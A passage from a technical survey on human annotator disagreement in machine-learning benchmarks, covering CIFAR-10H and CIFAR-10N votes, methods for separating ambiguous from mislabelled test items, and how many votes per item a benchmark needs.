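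Any soft label might have this effect, even one that isn't based on human votes. To test this, Peterson and colleagues trained the same networks on the 50,000 training images, then trained them further on the test images with different targets. One control replaced each image's votes with the average vote distribution of its class. Every cat then had the same soft label. It reflected how often people confuse cats with dogs in general, but not whether a particular cat looked like a dog.

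The table gives the average cross-entropy over the eight networks, calculated from Peterson and colleagues' results for each one. Lower is better. The last column is for CIFAR-10.1, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built.

| Target in the further training | Human votes, held-out images | Published labels, held-out images | Published labels, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published label | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
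| Average votes for the class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Votes for the image | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The votes for each image clearly helped the networks predict how people would vote on other images, and they did better than the class averages on all eight networks. The lowest possible value in that column is about 0.17, the average entropy of the votes in nats. On CIFAR-10.1, however, the class averages gave nearly all of the benefit, and for two of the eight networks they did slightly better than the image-level votes.

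Peterson and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from imitating human uncertainty, not just from using soft targets. Their results support this conclusion well for predicting votes. For recognising new photographs, the results suggest that knowing which classes people confuse helped almost as much as having about fifty votes on each image.

The paper's title also refers to robustness against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network fail. After a simple attack, cross-entropy was about half as high when networks were trained on the votes, and accuracy was better for five of the eight networks. A stronger attack, applied in repeated steps, still reduced accuracy to 1% or less with either kind of label.

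Collins and colleagues later repeated the comparison with three networks, varying the labels on 900 images. Cross-entropy against the votes on 3,000 held-out images was 2.03 after training with single labels and 1.33 after training with the CIFAR-10H votes, so the main finding held up. Uniform soft labels, which contained no human judgements, gave 1.60. They improved calibration about as much as the votes did, with an error of 0.203 against 0.201, compared with 0.277 for single labels. In that experiment, making the labels soft was enough to improve calibration, but training on real votes gave better predictions of the held-out votes.

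### Limits of the votes

The workers saw only the shrunken images. Battleday and colleagues compare low resolution to removing information and adding noise, and they distinguish the difficulty it causes from that of telling apart two things that really look alike. CIFAR-10H mixes both kinds of difficulty. The vote shares are fair for scoring a model that sees the same few pixels, but they are weak evidence of how people would label full-size pictures. The same applies to later estimates, based on these votes, of the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on CIFAR-10.

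Workers also had to choose exactly one of the ten labels and could not say that they were unable to tell, so some of the votes scattered across many classes are probably guesses. Collins and colleagues point out that if every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, all of them will choose the first. The vote will then be unanimous, with zero entropy, even though every annotator was almost completely undecided. A vote distribution shows how annotators differ from one another but not how unsure each of them is. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, asked annotators for probabilities instead.

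The time pressure makes isolated dissenting votes hard to interpret. The workers were told to work quickly and received a fixed fee, so, unlike the students who had checked the original labels, they earned more per hour by clicking faster. The attention checks removed only about 0.5% of the workers, and someone who recognised the obvious images but rushed through the difficult ones would have passed. A single "ship" vote on an image that nearly everyone else labelled "frog" is therefore weak evidence that the image is unclear, but fifteen "deer" votes out of fifty on a picture of a horse are hard to explain by haste.

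All the workers came from a single online marketplace, which probably matters less for recognising cats and trucks than for judging whether a comment is offensive. But users cannot check whether the votes differ by country, language or age, because the files don't include that information.

### CIFAR-10N

Because CIFAR-10H covers only the test set, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human labels for the 50,000 training images. Mechanical Turk workers also labelled their dataset, CIFAR-10N. Unlike CIFAR-10H, it was meant to contain realistic labelling mistakes for testing methods that learn from imperfect data, so Wei and colleagues did little to prevent them.

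Three workers labeled each image. The basic pay was $0.03 for ten images, or 0.3 cents per vote, compared with 0.75 cents in CIFAR-10H. Workers who completed more batches than average received large bonuses. Wei and colleagues blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern, and did not use the published labels to reject any work.

About 18% of the votes differed from the published labels. The corresponding rate in CIFAR-10H is at most about 12.5%, because the share of votes that differ from the majority label can never exceed half the mean entropy in bits. It is probably far lower, since most contested images had so few dissenters. The comparison shows that the amount of disagreement in a dataset depends on how its makers collect the votes, as well as on how ambiguous the images are. It cannot show whether pay, checks or incentives mattered most, because the two projects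 differed in all three.

All three workers agreed on 60.3% of the CIFAR-10N images, while votes were unanimous on only 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images. The CIFAR-10N share is higher, despite that dataset's less careful work, because three people agree more easily than fifty. Shares of unanimous items are comparable only between datasets with similar numbers of votes per item.

Taking the majority of the three votes, with a random choice when all three differed, halved the disagreement with the published labels to 9.0%. Some of the remaining disagreement was not due to carelessness. All three workers agreed with one another on 60.3% of the images and matched the published label on 59.8%, so on about 240 images all three chose the same label, but not the published one.

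Wei and colleagues also measured how much training on these labels lowers a model's accuracy. A standard network reached 92.9% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the published labels, 87.8% after training on the majority labels, and between 85% and 86.5% after training on one vote per image. They then made artificial labels in which each class was mistaken for each other class exactly as often as in the human data, but on randomly chosen images. The network scored between 4 and 9 percentage points higher after training on these than on the human labels. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, where a wrong label looks plausible and a network learns it more readily.

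## Telling ambiguous items from mislabelled ones

With about fifty votes on each image, as in CIFAR-10H, a benchmark's makers can tell a wrong label from an ambiguous image. Most annotators agree on a different label when the published one is wrong, but they split when the image allows more than one answer. The distinction matters because a wrong label needs replacing, while a disputed one has no obvious replacement.

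### Sorting items by their votes

The share of votes for the published label, the margin and the entropy are enough for a first sort. The table shows four invented images, each with fifty votes and the published label "cat".

| Votes | Share for "cat" | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 cat, 1 dog | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.14 | clear |
| 47 frog, 2 cat, 1 dog | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.38 | mislabelled |
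| 28 cat, 22 dog | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.99 | ambiguous |
| 9 cat, 8 dog, 8 deer, 7 bird, 6 frog, 5 horse, 4 airplane, 3 ship | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.92 | scattered |

Telling all four images apart takes more than one column. The clear and mislabelled images both have a high margin and low entropy, and differ only in the share for the published label. The ambiguous and scattered images both have a low margin but differ in entropy. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the competing labels, which is about 2 for the ambiguous image and 7.6 for the scattered one.

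The sort then takes two steps:

1. If the margin is at least 0.8, annotators largely agree. The item is clear if they agree on the published label and probably mislabelled if they agree on another.
2. If the margin is lower, look at the entropy. Up to about 1.5 bits, the votes are concentrated on two or three labels and the item is ambiguous. Above that, the item is probably unreadable, or none of the labels fits it.

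The cut-offs are a choice, and someone should review the items close to them. When only two labels received votes, a margin of 0.8 means a split of 90% to 10%. Under this rule, an image published as "cat" with 30 votes for "dog" and 20 for "cat" counts as ambiguous, even though its majority label differs from its published one.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) reduces an image's votes to one score. The score starts at 1, subtracts the published label's share of the votes, and adds the largest share of any other label. It runs from 0 to 2, and the four images above score 0.04, 1.90, 0.88 and 0.98. The score identifies mislabelled items well but barely separates ambiguous items from scattered ones. On CIFAR-10H, more than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

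Real CIFAR-10 test images fit all four patterns. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022) shows an airplane that every CIFAR-10H worker recognised, and a landscape published as "deer", of such poor quality that workers confused it with every other class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), in which five people checked each suspect label, gives examples of the other two patterns. Most of the five agreed that one picture published as "cat" showed a frog. They reached no majority on another, published as "automobile", when the alternative was "airplane".

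In another image from Lefort and colleagues, workers often mistook the face of a black cat for the horns of a wild deer. The published label, "cat", is correct, but if enough workers had made this mistake, the votes would have looked just like those on a mislabelled image.

The error rates that Goh and colleagues report imply that the majority label differs from the published one on about 77 of the 10,000 images. These include any clearly mislabelled images, but also images with close votes that happened to go against the published label and any images that most people misread. The votes can therefore reveal at most about 77 mislabelled images.

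### Where the spread comes from

A split vote has many possible causes. If a benchmark includes pickup trucks but its instructions don't say whether they count as trucks, annotators will split between "truck" and "automobile" on every pickup, as they would on a blurred picture of an ordinary truck. Votes can also split because annotators click carelessly or because they genuinely read a sentence differently.

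Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a way of separating such causes from survey research and psychological testing. They treat a label as a measurement that can go wrong in several ways:

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is people's shared reading of the item. The other terms are the sources of spread in the labels.

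| Term | Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_j$ | The item is hard for everyone | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" | Clearer guidelines, trial runs on doubtful items |
| $\rho_i$ | An annotator has a lasting tendency | Someone without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time | Screening, practice rounds |
| $\sigma_{ijt}$ | An annotator slips on one occasion | Someone who knows the planets marks a true claim about Venus as false | Shorter sessions, checks on response time |
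| $\delta_{ij}$ | Annotators hold different but stable readings | One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does | Keep the variation and record it |

The framework has no separate term for unclear instructions. Chew and colleagues list clearer guidelines as a remedy for item difficulty. This makes sense for the pickups, since the missing rule affects everyone who labels them.

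Researchers can separate slips from stable readings only by asking the same person about the same item more than once, because a slip will usually disappear the second time while a real difference of interpretation will remain. CIFAR-10H has only one vote per worker on each image, so researchers cannot use it for this check. It includes worker identifiers and reaction times, but a single considered vote for "deer" could still be either a mistake or a defensible reading.

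### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used such a second look to build a dataset, *VariErr NLI*. The task is natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

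At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label on an item as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own explanation. If at least one of them did, the label counts as a legitimate reading, even if the others rejected it.

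In one item, the premise is that newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. In the first round, two annotators chose "neutral", one chose "entailment" and one chose "contradiction", which looks like strong disagreement. In the second round, all four accepted the explanations for "neutral", which were that the premise gives no maximum price. The two annotators who had chosen the other labels rejected their own explanations, leaving "neutral" as the only valid label.

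Votes from the other annotators would have given a different result, because two of them accepted the explanation for "contradiction" even though the annotator who wrote it no longer did. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose the writer's own judgement as the stricter definition of an error, but an annotator may stand by a mistake, or may abandon a defensible reading after seeing that the others wrote something else.

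Before the second round, annotators had given the 500 items 878 labels, counting a repeated label on the same item once. Self-judgement removed 129 of these, or 15%. The remaining 749 averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement was not error by this definition. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic like kappa that allows for many annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the withdrawn labels. GPT-4 did best among the systems of the time but worse than people.

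Annotators' explanations can also show that they read a sentence differently even when they all chose the same label. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 items and found that annotators sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2026) extends this work by comparing annotators' labels, the similarity of their explanations and the kind of reasoning they used.

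Chew and colleagues applied their framework to the VariErr data with two definitions of error. They first counted any label that differed from the one with the most support in the second round. Errors then depended mainly on the item, with a standard deviation on the log-odds scale of 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators. When they instead counted labels that annotators had given and later rejected themselves, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 between items and rose to 1.19 between annotators. They conclude that the task is closer to one with several valid readings than to one with a single truth.

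That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. With only four annotators, large variation between them may just mean that one or two were more willing to admit mistakes. The estimate for momentary slips is also weak, because nobody labelled the items twice. Instead, Chew and colleagues scored each label in two ways and treated the scores as repeated trials. The framework is most useful as a guide to what data a project should collect, and its estimates for this dataset are provisional.

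### Finding suspect labels with a classifier

Most benchmarks have neither fifty votes per item nor written explanations. Northcutt and colleagues therefore used classifiers to select suspicious items from ten well-known test sets, then paid people to check them. The selection method is called confident learning.

1. Train a classifier and have it give class probabilities for test items whose labels it did not learn from. For CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues trained a network on the training set, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on part of the test set and had it predict the rest.
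2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class over all items published under it. This average is the threshold for the class. It allows for the classifier being more confident about some classes than others.
3. Assign each item to the class whose threshold its probability reaches, taking the most probable class if there are several. An item published as "cat" but assigned to "frog" counts as a likely error.
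4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels in the test set are wrong, and flag that many items. Start with those for which the published label's probability falls furthest below that of the best alternative.

Five workers on Mechanical Turk then checked each flagged item. They saw typical examples of the published class and of the class the classifier predicted, and chose one, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an item as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the published label. The table gives their results for five of the test sets, including the handwritten digits of MNIST and the film reviews of IMDB.

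| Test set | Flagged and checked | "Errors" | Agreed correction | Both labels | Neither label | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| IMDB | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | – | – | 552 |

On CIFAR-10, the workers upheld the published label for 221 of the 275 flagged images. Of the 54 "errors", only 18 had an agreed correction, and 32 had no majority for any answer. If two workers chose "automobile", two chose "airplane" and one chose neither, the image counted as an error, although it would be ambiguous by the vote patterns above. The 54 errors are 0.54% of the test set, but the 18 with an agreed correction are only 0.18%. The paper's headline estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across the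 ten test sets also mixes mislabelled items with ambiguous ones.

The count also leaves out errors that the classifier did not flag. To estimate these on ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues and an experienced labeller reviewed 1,000 unflagged images and found a problem with 16% of them. They concluded that close to 20% of ImageNet's labels are errors, not 6%. But on more than half of the problem images, both the original label and the classifier's suggestion applied. The reviewers agreed that the suggestion should replace the original label on only 3.2% of the unflagged images.

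The checkers could also be wrong. One ImageNet picture with the published label "tick" shows a camel spider. The workers accepted the classifier's label, "scorpion", which is also wrong. On the flagged images that both groups reviewed, workers chose the classifier's label for 25% and experts for 18%, while experts more often chose neither label. Offering people two labels seems to have led some of them to choose the better of two wrong answers.

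Human votes on CIFAR-10 provide a separate check on the flagging. Zhang and Evans ran confident learning with their own network and compared the flagged images with the votes in CIFAR-10H. More than 30% of the flagged images had a score of 0, meaning that every worker had chosen the published label. Fewer than a quarter scored above 0.5, regardless of how many images they flagged. This is consistent with Northcutt and colleagues' result that people confirmed 20% of the flagged CIFAR-10 images. Flagged images are worth checking, but most flags on this test set were false alarms.

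### Effect on model rankings

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10, using both the published and the corrected labels. Removing or correcting the errors did not change the models' rankings on the actual test sets. The paper's title uses "destabilize" to refer to two other results.

They first ranked the models only on the images with an agreed correction. On ImageNet's 1,428 such images, the large network NASNet came first by the published labels but 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, moved from last to first. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 likewise overtook the larger VGG-19 under the corrected labels.

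This reversal is partly arithmetic. A model that gives the published answer on one of these images is wrong by the corrected label, so a high score on one set of labels limits the score on the other. But the reversal also shows that the larger models reproduced more of the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned systematic labelling mistakes from the training data, or that researchers may have tuned them to score well on the published labels. They don't say which explanation is right.

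The CIFAR-10 result is based on only 18 images. VGG-11 matched the corrected label on 12 of them and VGG-19 on 7, so the reversal depends on a difference of five images. The corrections also all came from one VGG network's suggestions, which may have favoured models that make similar predictions.

Northcutt and colleagues also simulated test sets with more errors by randomly removing correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels when correctable images made up 9% of the ImageNet test set instead of 2.9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 at about 6%. In the abstract, they call this an increase of "just 5%", but correctable images would have to become about thirty times as common, up from about 0.2%. CIFAR-10 has only 18 of them, so reaching 6% means shrinking the test set to about 300 images. The simulation is a reasonable warning about badly labelled private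 datasets, but it gives little reason to doubt published CIFAR-10 rankings.

### Combining votes with a model's predictions

When an item has only a few votes, a classifier's predictions can provide additional evidence. CROWDLAB, the method of Goh and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' votes. It treats each vote as a prediction that puts most of its probability on the chosen label and divides the rest equally among the others. The weights depend on how often each annotator agrees with other annotators and how often the classifier agrees with the majority.

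Suppose annotators are right 91% of the time and there are ten classes, so a vote for "cat" gives a probability of 0.91 to "cat" and 0.01 to every other label. The classifier gives 0.95 to "frog" and 0.02 to "cat". If one annotator has voted "cat", and the vote and the classifier have equal weight, "frog" wins by 0.48 to 0.465. With five votes for "cat", each with the same weight as the classifier, "cat" wins by 0.76 to 0.17. The classifier can overturn a single vote but has little effect on a large panel that agrees.

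Goh and colleagues tested how well this finds wrong majority labels in three versions of CIFAR-10H. One used votes mainly from the least accurate workers, one had one to five votes per image, and one had all the votes. Their classifier was a Swin Transformer, a strong image model at the time. For each method, the table shows how many of the 100 majority labels it ranked as most suspicious differed from the published label. The counts follow from the relative rates in their results.

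| Version of CIFAR-10H | Share of annotators who agree | CROWDLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate workers | 25 | 83 |
| One to five votes per image | 17 | 72 |
| All votes, about 50 per image | 33 | 37 |

The gain is large when votes are few or unreliable. With only one vote on an image, the share of annotators who agree is always 100%, so it cannot reveal a mistake. With fifty votes per image the gain nearly disappears, and with a weaker classifier, ResNet-18, it disappears entirely. The test also assumes that the published labels are correct. If the majority vote is "frog" and the published label is wrongly "cat", the majority vote counts as wrong. This could matter for the full dataset, where the two differ on only about 77 images.

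Lefort and colleagues' method, WAUM, identifies images that are hard for a network to learn. It measures how far the network's score for a worker's label is above the runner-up's, or below those of the leading labels, and averages these margins over training. It then averages across the workers who labelled the image, giving more weight to those who seem reliable on the class that the network predicts. A low value means that the network never reliably learned to predict the workers' labels, which can happen because the image is ambiguous or because the labels are wrong.

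On the full CIFAR-10H data, WAUM ranks images much as entropy does, so it adds little. Lefort and colleagues used it to remove the worst 1% of images before training. Accuracy on other images was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% when they combined votes the same way but removed no images. This difference is well within the variation between runs. Calibration did not change.

The gains were larger on LabelMe, a set of 1,000 training images with one to three votes each. Removing the worst 1% of images raised the accuracy of CoNAL, a method that models the confusions annotators share, from 88.1% to 89.2%. On a set of music recordings, accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 64.5%, but calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.27. Like CROWDLAB, WAUM is most useful where votes are scarce. But these results come from cleaning training data and don't show that removing the same items from a test set would make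 its scores more trustworthy.

Using a classifier to find mislabelled items in a test set can also bias the scores in that classifier's favour. If people check only the items where the classifier disagrees with the published label, every correction to its preferred label raises its score, while mistakes it shares with the published labels go unnoticed. Votes from people who have not seen any model's suggestion avoid this problem.

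### Correcting, removing or marking an item

Correcting the label is the best choice when annotators largely agree on a different one and someone has checked that they did not all misread the item. For CIFAR-10, that check should use the original photograph where it survives, because the published label may depend on detail missing from the small copy. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, as Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge about their own corrections, so the makers should keep the old label alongside the new one. Doing so also keeps earlier scores comparable. The 18 agreed corrections on CIFAR-10 can change a model's accuracy by at most 0.18 percentage points, which matters only when models' scores are very close.

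It makes sense to remove items that nobody can read or that no label fits, since no answer to them would show that a model is right. For their corrected scores, Northcutt and colleagues removed every flagged image that had no single agreed label, which came to 36 images on CIFAR-10. The checkers had reached no majority on most of these, so the rule also removes items that are merely ambiguous. Removing disputed items changes a model's measured accuracy. When Zhang and Evans let one classifier skip the 2% of CIFAR-10 images with a score above 0.7, its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, although the classifier was the same.

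It is usually better to keep ambiguous items and mark them. The makers can publish the vote distribution with each label and report accuracy separately for clear and disputed items. Users who want only clear items can remove the disputed ones themselves, but they can't restore items the makers have deleted. The drawback is the cost of collecting votes, though a classifier can reduce it by choosing which items need more. If the disagreement comes from a gap in the instructions, as with the pickup trucks, none of the three options fixes the cause, and the makers should add the missing rule and collect new votes on the affected items.

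## How many votes an item needs

Sorting items by their votes works only if a different group of annotators would have voted similarly. CIFAR-10H has about fifty votes per image, but *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers collect only one to five per item. A few votes are enough to find the majority label of a clear item, but measuring how much people disagree takes many more. On a fixed budget, each extra vote on one item leaves less money for other items.

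### Votes as a sample

An item's annotators can be treated as a random sample of all the people who might have labelled it. Suppose 60% of those people would call an image "cat" and 40% would call it "dog". Count each vote for "cat" as 1 and each vote for "dog" as 0. A single vote then has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the population that would say "cat". Averaging $n$ independent votes divides this variance by $n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the vote share and $p$, is the square root of the result:

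$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With five votes, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 5}$, or 0.22, so the sample could easily show 40% or 80% for "cat". By the earlier formula for majority labels, the minority label, "dog", wins 32% of the time. The table gives these figures for other numbers of votes, along with the average entropy of the sample. The entropy of the whole population is 0.97 bits.

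| Votes | Standard error | Chance that "dog" wins | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 35% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.11 | 17% | 0.94 |
| 51 | 0.07 | 7% | 0.96 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.96 |

Halving the standard error of an item's estimated vote split takes four times as many votes. The number of votes needed to identify the majority label depends on how evenly people are split. To keep the chance of the minority label winning below 5%, a 90/10 item needs only three votes, a 60/40 item needs about 65, and a 55/45 item needs about 270. It makes sense to collect a few votes on every item, then more where the first annotators disagree. This will miss some ambiguous items, since three votes on a 60/40 item are unanimous 28% of the time.

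In practice, researchers know the votes and want to infer what share of the population would choose a label. If 30 of 50 annotators chose "cat", a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 46% to 72%. Because the interval includes 50%, even CIFAR-10H has too few votes to determine which label most people would choose for such an image.

The formula fails for unanimous votes because it gives a standard error of zero. If a share $d$ of the population would dissent, the chance that 51 annotators all agree is $(1-d)^{51}$. This falls to 5% when $d$ is 0.057, so after 51 unanimous votes a true dissent rate of up to about 6% is still plausible. After five unanimous votes, a rate of up to 45% is still plausible. Five unanimous votes therefore can't distinguish an obvious cat from an image that a third of people would call a dog.

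All these figures hold only if the annotators are a fair sample of the people whose judgement matters. More votes from the same online marketplace give a more precise estimate of what its workers would say, but they don't show whether other people would agree.

### Why few votes make entropy too low

Entropy calculated from a few votes is, on average, lower than the entropy of the population. A single vote always has zero entropy, even if the population is evenly split. With five votes on the 60/40 image, the entropy is 0.97 (the true value) in 58% of samples, 0.72 in 34% and 0 in 9%.

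With other numbers of votes, a sample's entropy can exceed the true value, but only slightly. The entropy curve is nearly flat around an even split and steep near unanimity, so a sample that is too even gains little entropy, while one that is too lopsided loses a lot. Small samples also miss rare labels. A label that 5% of people would choose is missing from five votes 77% of the time, and from 51 votes 7% of the time.

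When the number of votes $n$ is fairly large, the measured entropy is too low by about $(m-1)/(2n \ln 2)$ bits on average, where $m is the number of labels that people would use. For 51 votes, this is 0.014 bits with two labels and 0.13 bits with ten. The first is negligible, but the second is half the mean entropy of CIFAR-10H, so the images there with the most scattered votes are probably somewhat more disputed than their measured entropy indicates. Estimates of the Bayes error from few votes are too low for a similar reason.

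Entropies are comparable only between items with similar numbers of votes. An item with three votes, as in CIFAR-10N, can only have an entropy of 0, 0.92 or 1.58 bits. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured how well small samples of votes rank items by ambiguity, using ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for natural language inference with 100 votes each. Entropy from three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with entropy from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty.

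Kohli also trained language models on soft labels made from different numbers of votes. For each number, the table shows how much of the benefit of 100 votes over majority labels the models achieved on new items. Kohli measured this in two ways, by how close the model's probabilities came to the vote distribution and by how well the model's entropy tracked the annotators' entropy.

| Votes per item | Matching the vote distribution | Identifying ambiguous items |
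|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Matching the distribution depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares. These percentages are probably too optimistic for test sets, because a model in training can average out noise across thousands of items, but anyone marking a test item as ambiguous has only that item's votes. The correlations of 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85 are a better guide for marking ambiguous items.

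*Polarisation* is the extent to which annotators' opinions fall into separate camps. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarisation became more reliable with up to about 20 annotators per item, but improved little beyond that. Some variability remained however many annotators there were.

### More items or more votes

Suppose a benchmark's makers can afford a fixed number of votes, $B$, and want to know how often a model agrees with people. They can collect $K$ votes on each of $N$ items, with $N \times K = B$. If different annotators vote on each item, the variance of the model's average agreement is

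$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{vote}}^2}{NK} = \frac{K\sigma_{\text{item}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{vote}}^2}{B}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{item}}^2$ is the variance between items, since the model does better on some than on others, and $\sigma_{\text{vote}}^2$ is the variance between votes on the same item. Raising $K$ increases the first term on the right and leaves the second unchanged, so one vote per item is best. If the two variances are equal, using five votes per item instead of one triples the variance of the score. A second vote on the same item only reduces the noise from annotators, while a vote on a new item also reduces the noise from the choice of items.

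This assumes that new items cost nothing beyond their votes. If finding and preparing an item costs as much as $c$ votes, the best number of votes per item is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_{\text{vote}}^2/\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}$. For example, if the two variances are equal and $c = 9$, the best number is three.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that when there are two classes and the labels are noisy, collecting one label on each of many items is a better way to choose the more accurate of two classifiers than taking majority votes on fewer items. For example, suppose two classifiers disagree on every item in a pool, the better one is right on 60% of the items, and annotators are right 80% of the time. With one vote on each of 300 items, the better classifier scores higher about 98% of the time. With three votes on each of 100 items, the majority labels are more accurate, but the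 better classifier scores higher only about 95% of the time.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with real annotators in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a study of machine translation. Three professional translators rated each translation by marking its errors. The translations covered 181 documents and came from 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and checked how often significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings on half as many documents.

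Riley and colleagues also found that rankings were much more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, because a harsh rater then marked down all the systems alike. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without this constraint. They had only three ratings per translation, so they could not test larger panels, and they warn that the recommendation may not suit untrained annotators.

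### When scores use the whole vote distribution

The argument for single votes applies only when the score is an average over votes. Some scores, such as total variation, instead compare a model's probabilities with the vote distribution. For two labels, total variation is the gap between the model's probability for a label and that label's vote share. Suppose again that 60% of people would say "cat". Model A gives "cat" the correct probability of 0.6, and model B gives it 0.7. The table shows the average gap between each model's probability and the observed vote share.

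| Votes per item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With one vote, the observed share is always 0 or 1. B seems slightly better because the share is more often 1 than 0, and B is closer to 1. Adding more one-vote items like this one would only make the wrong ranking look more certain, whereas collecting more votes per item corrects it. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem because it is an average over votes, so single votes on enough items will rank the models correctly.

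In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues used simulations to study the trade-off between more items and more ratings per item when ratings are on a numerical scale. They fitted statistical models to seven datasets, including comments rated for toxicity and tweets rated for offensiveness. With the fitted models, they generated human ratings and the responses of two AI models, one that answered just as people did and one with added error. They then looked for the numbers of items and ratings at which the better model's advantage became statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

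With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference in mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean response and the mean human rating. That is 25,000 ratings, far more than most test sets have. For this measure and another that compares whole distributions, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items. They report the opposite for a measure that counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human mean. This count often stays the same when the ratings shift a little, so extra ratings on an item add less.

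Their detailed results only partly support that contrast. When the models differed a lot, the count of wins did best with 5 to 50 ratings per item on six of the datasets, and mean absolute error did best with 50 to 100. When the models differed less, both measures did best with 100 on those six datasets. The simulated models also gave as many responses per item as the annotators did, so raising that number averaged out randomness in the models as well as in the human ratings. A classifier that always gives the same answer would benefit less.

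*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the next study from the same group, tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 votes on tasks with separate categories. For each dataset, the table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant difference between two simulated models, and the number of votes per item that worked best at that budget. DICES contains chatbot conversations judged for safety, D3code contains texts judged in 21 countries for offensiveness, and the two Jobs rows are for questions about tweets on employment.

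| Dataset | Possible labels | Accuracy: total votes | Accuracy: votes per item | Total variation: total votes | Total variation: votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy against the majority label, one or two votes per item usually worked best, as in the translation study, except on the question with twelve labels. For total variation, the best number was in the dozens or hundreds. In further simulations with one label more common than the rest, the best number for accuracy rose from 1 vote per item with two labels to 10 with five labels and 80 with twelve. When people spread their votes over many labels, a single vote often differs from the most popular label.

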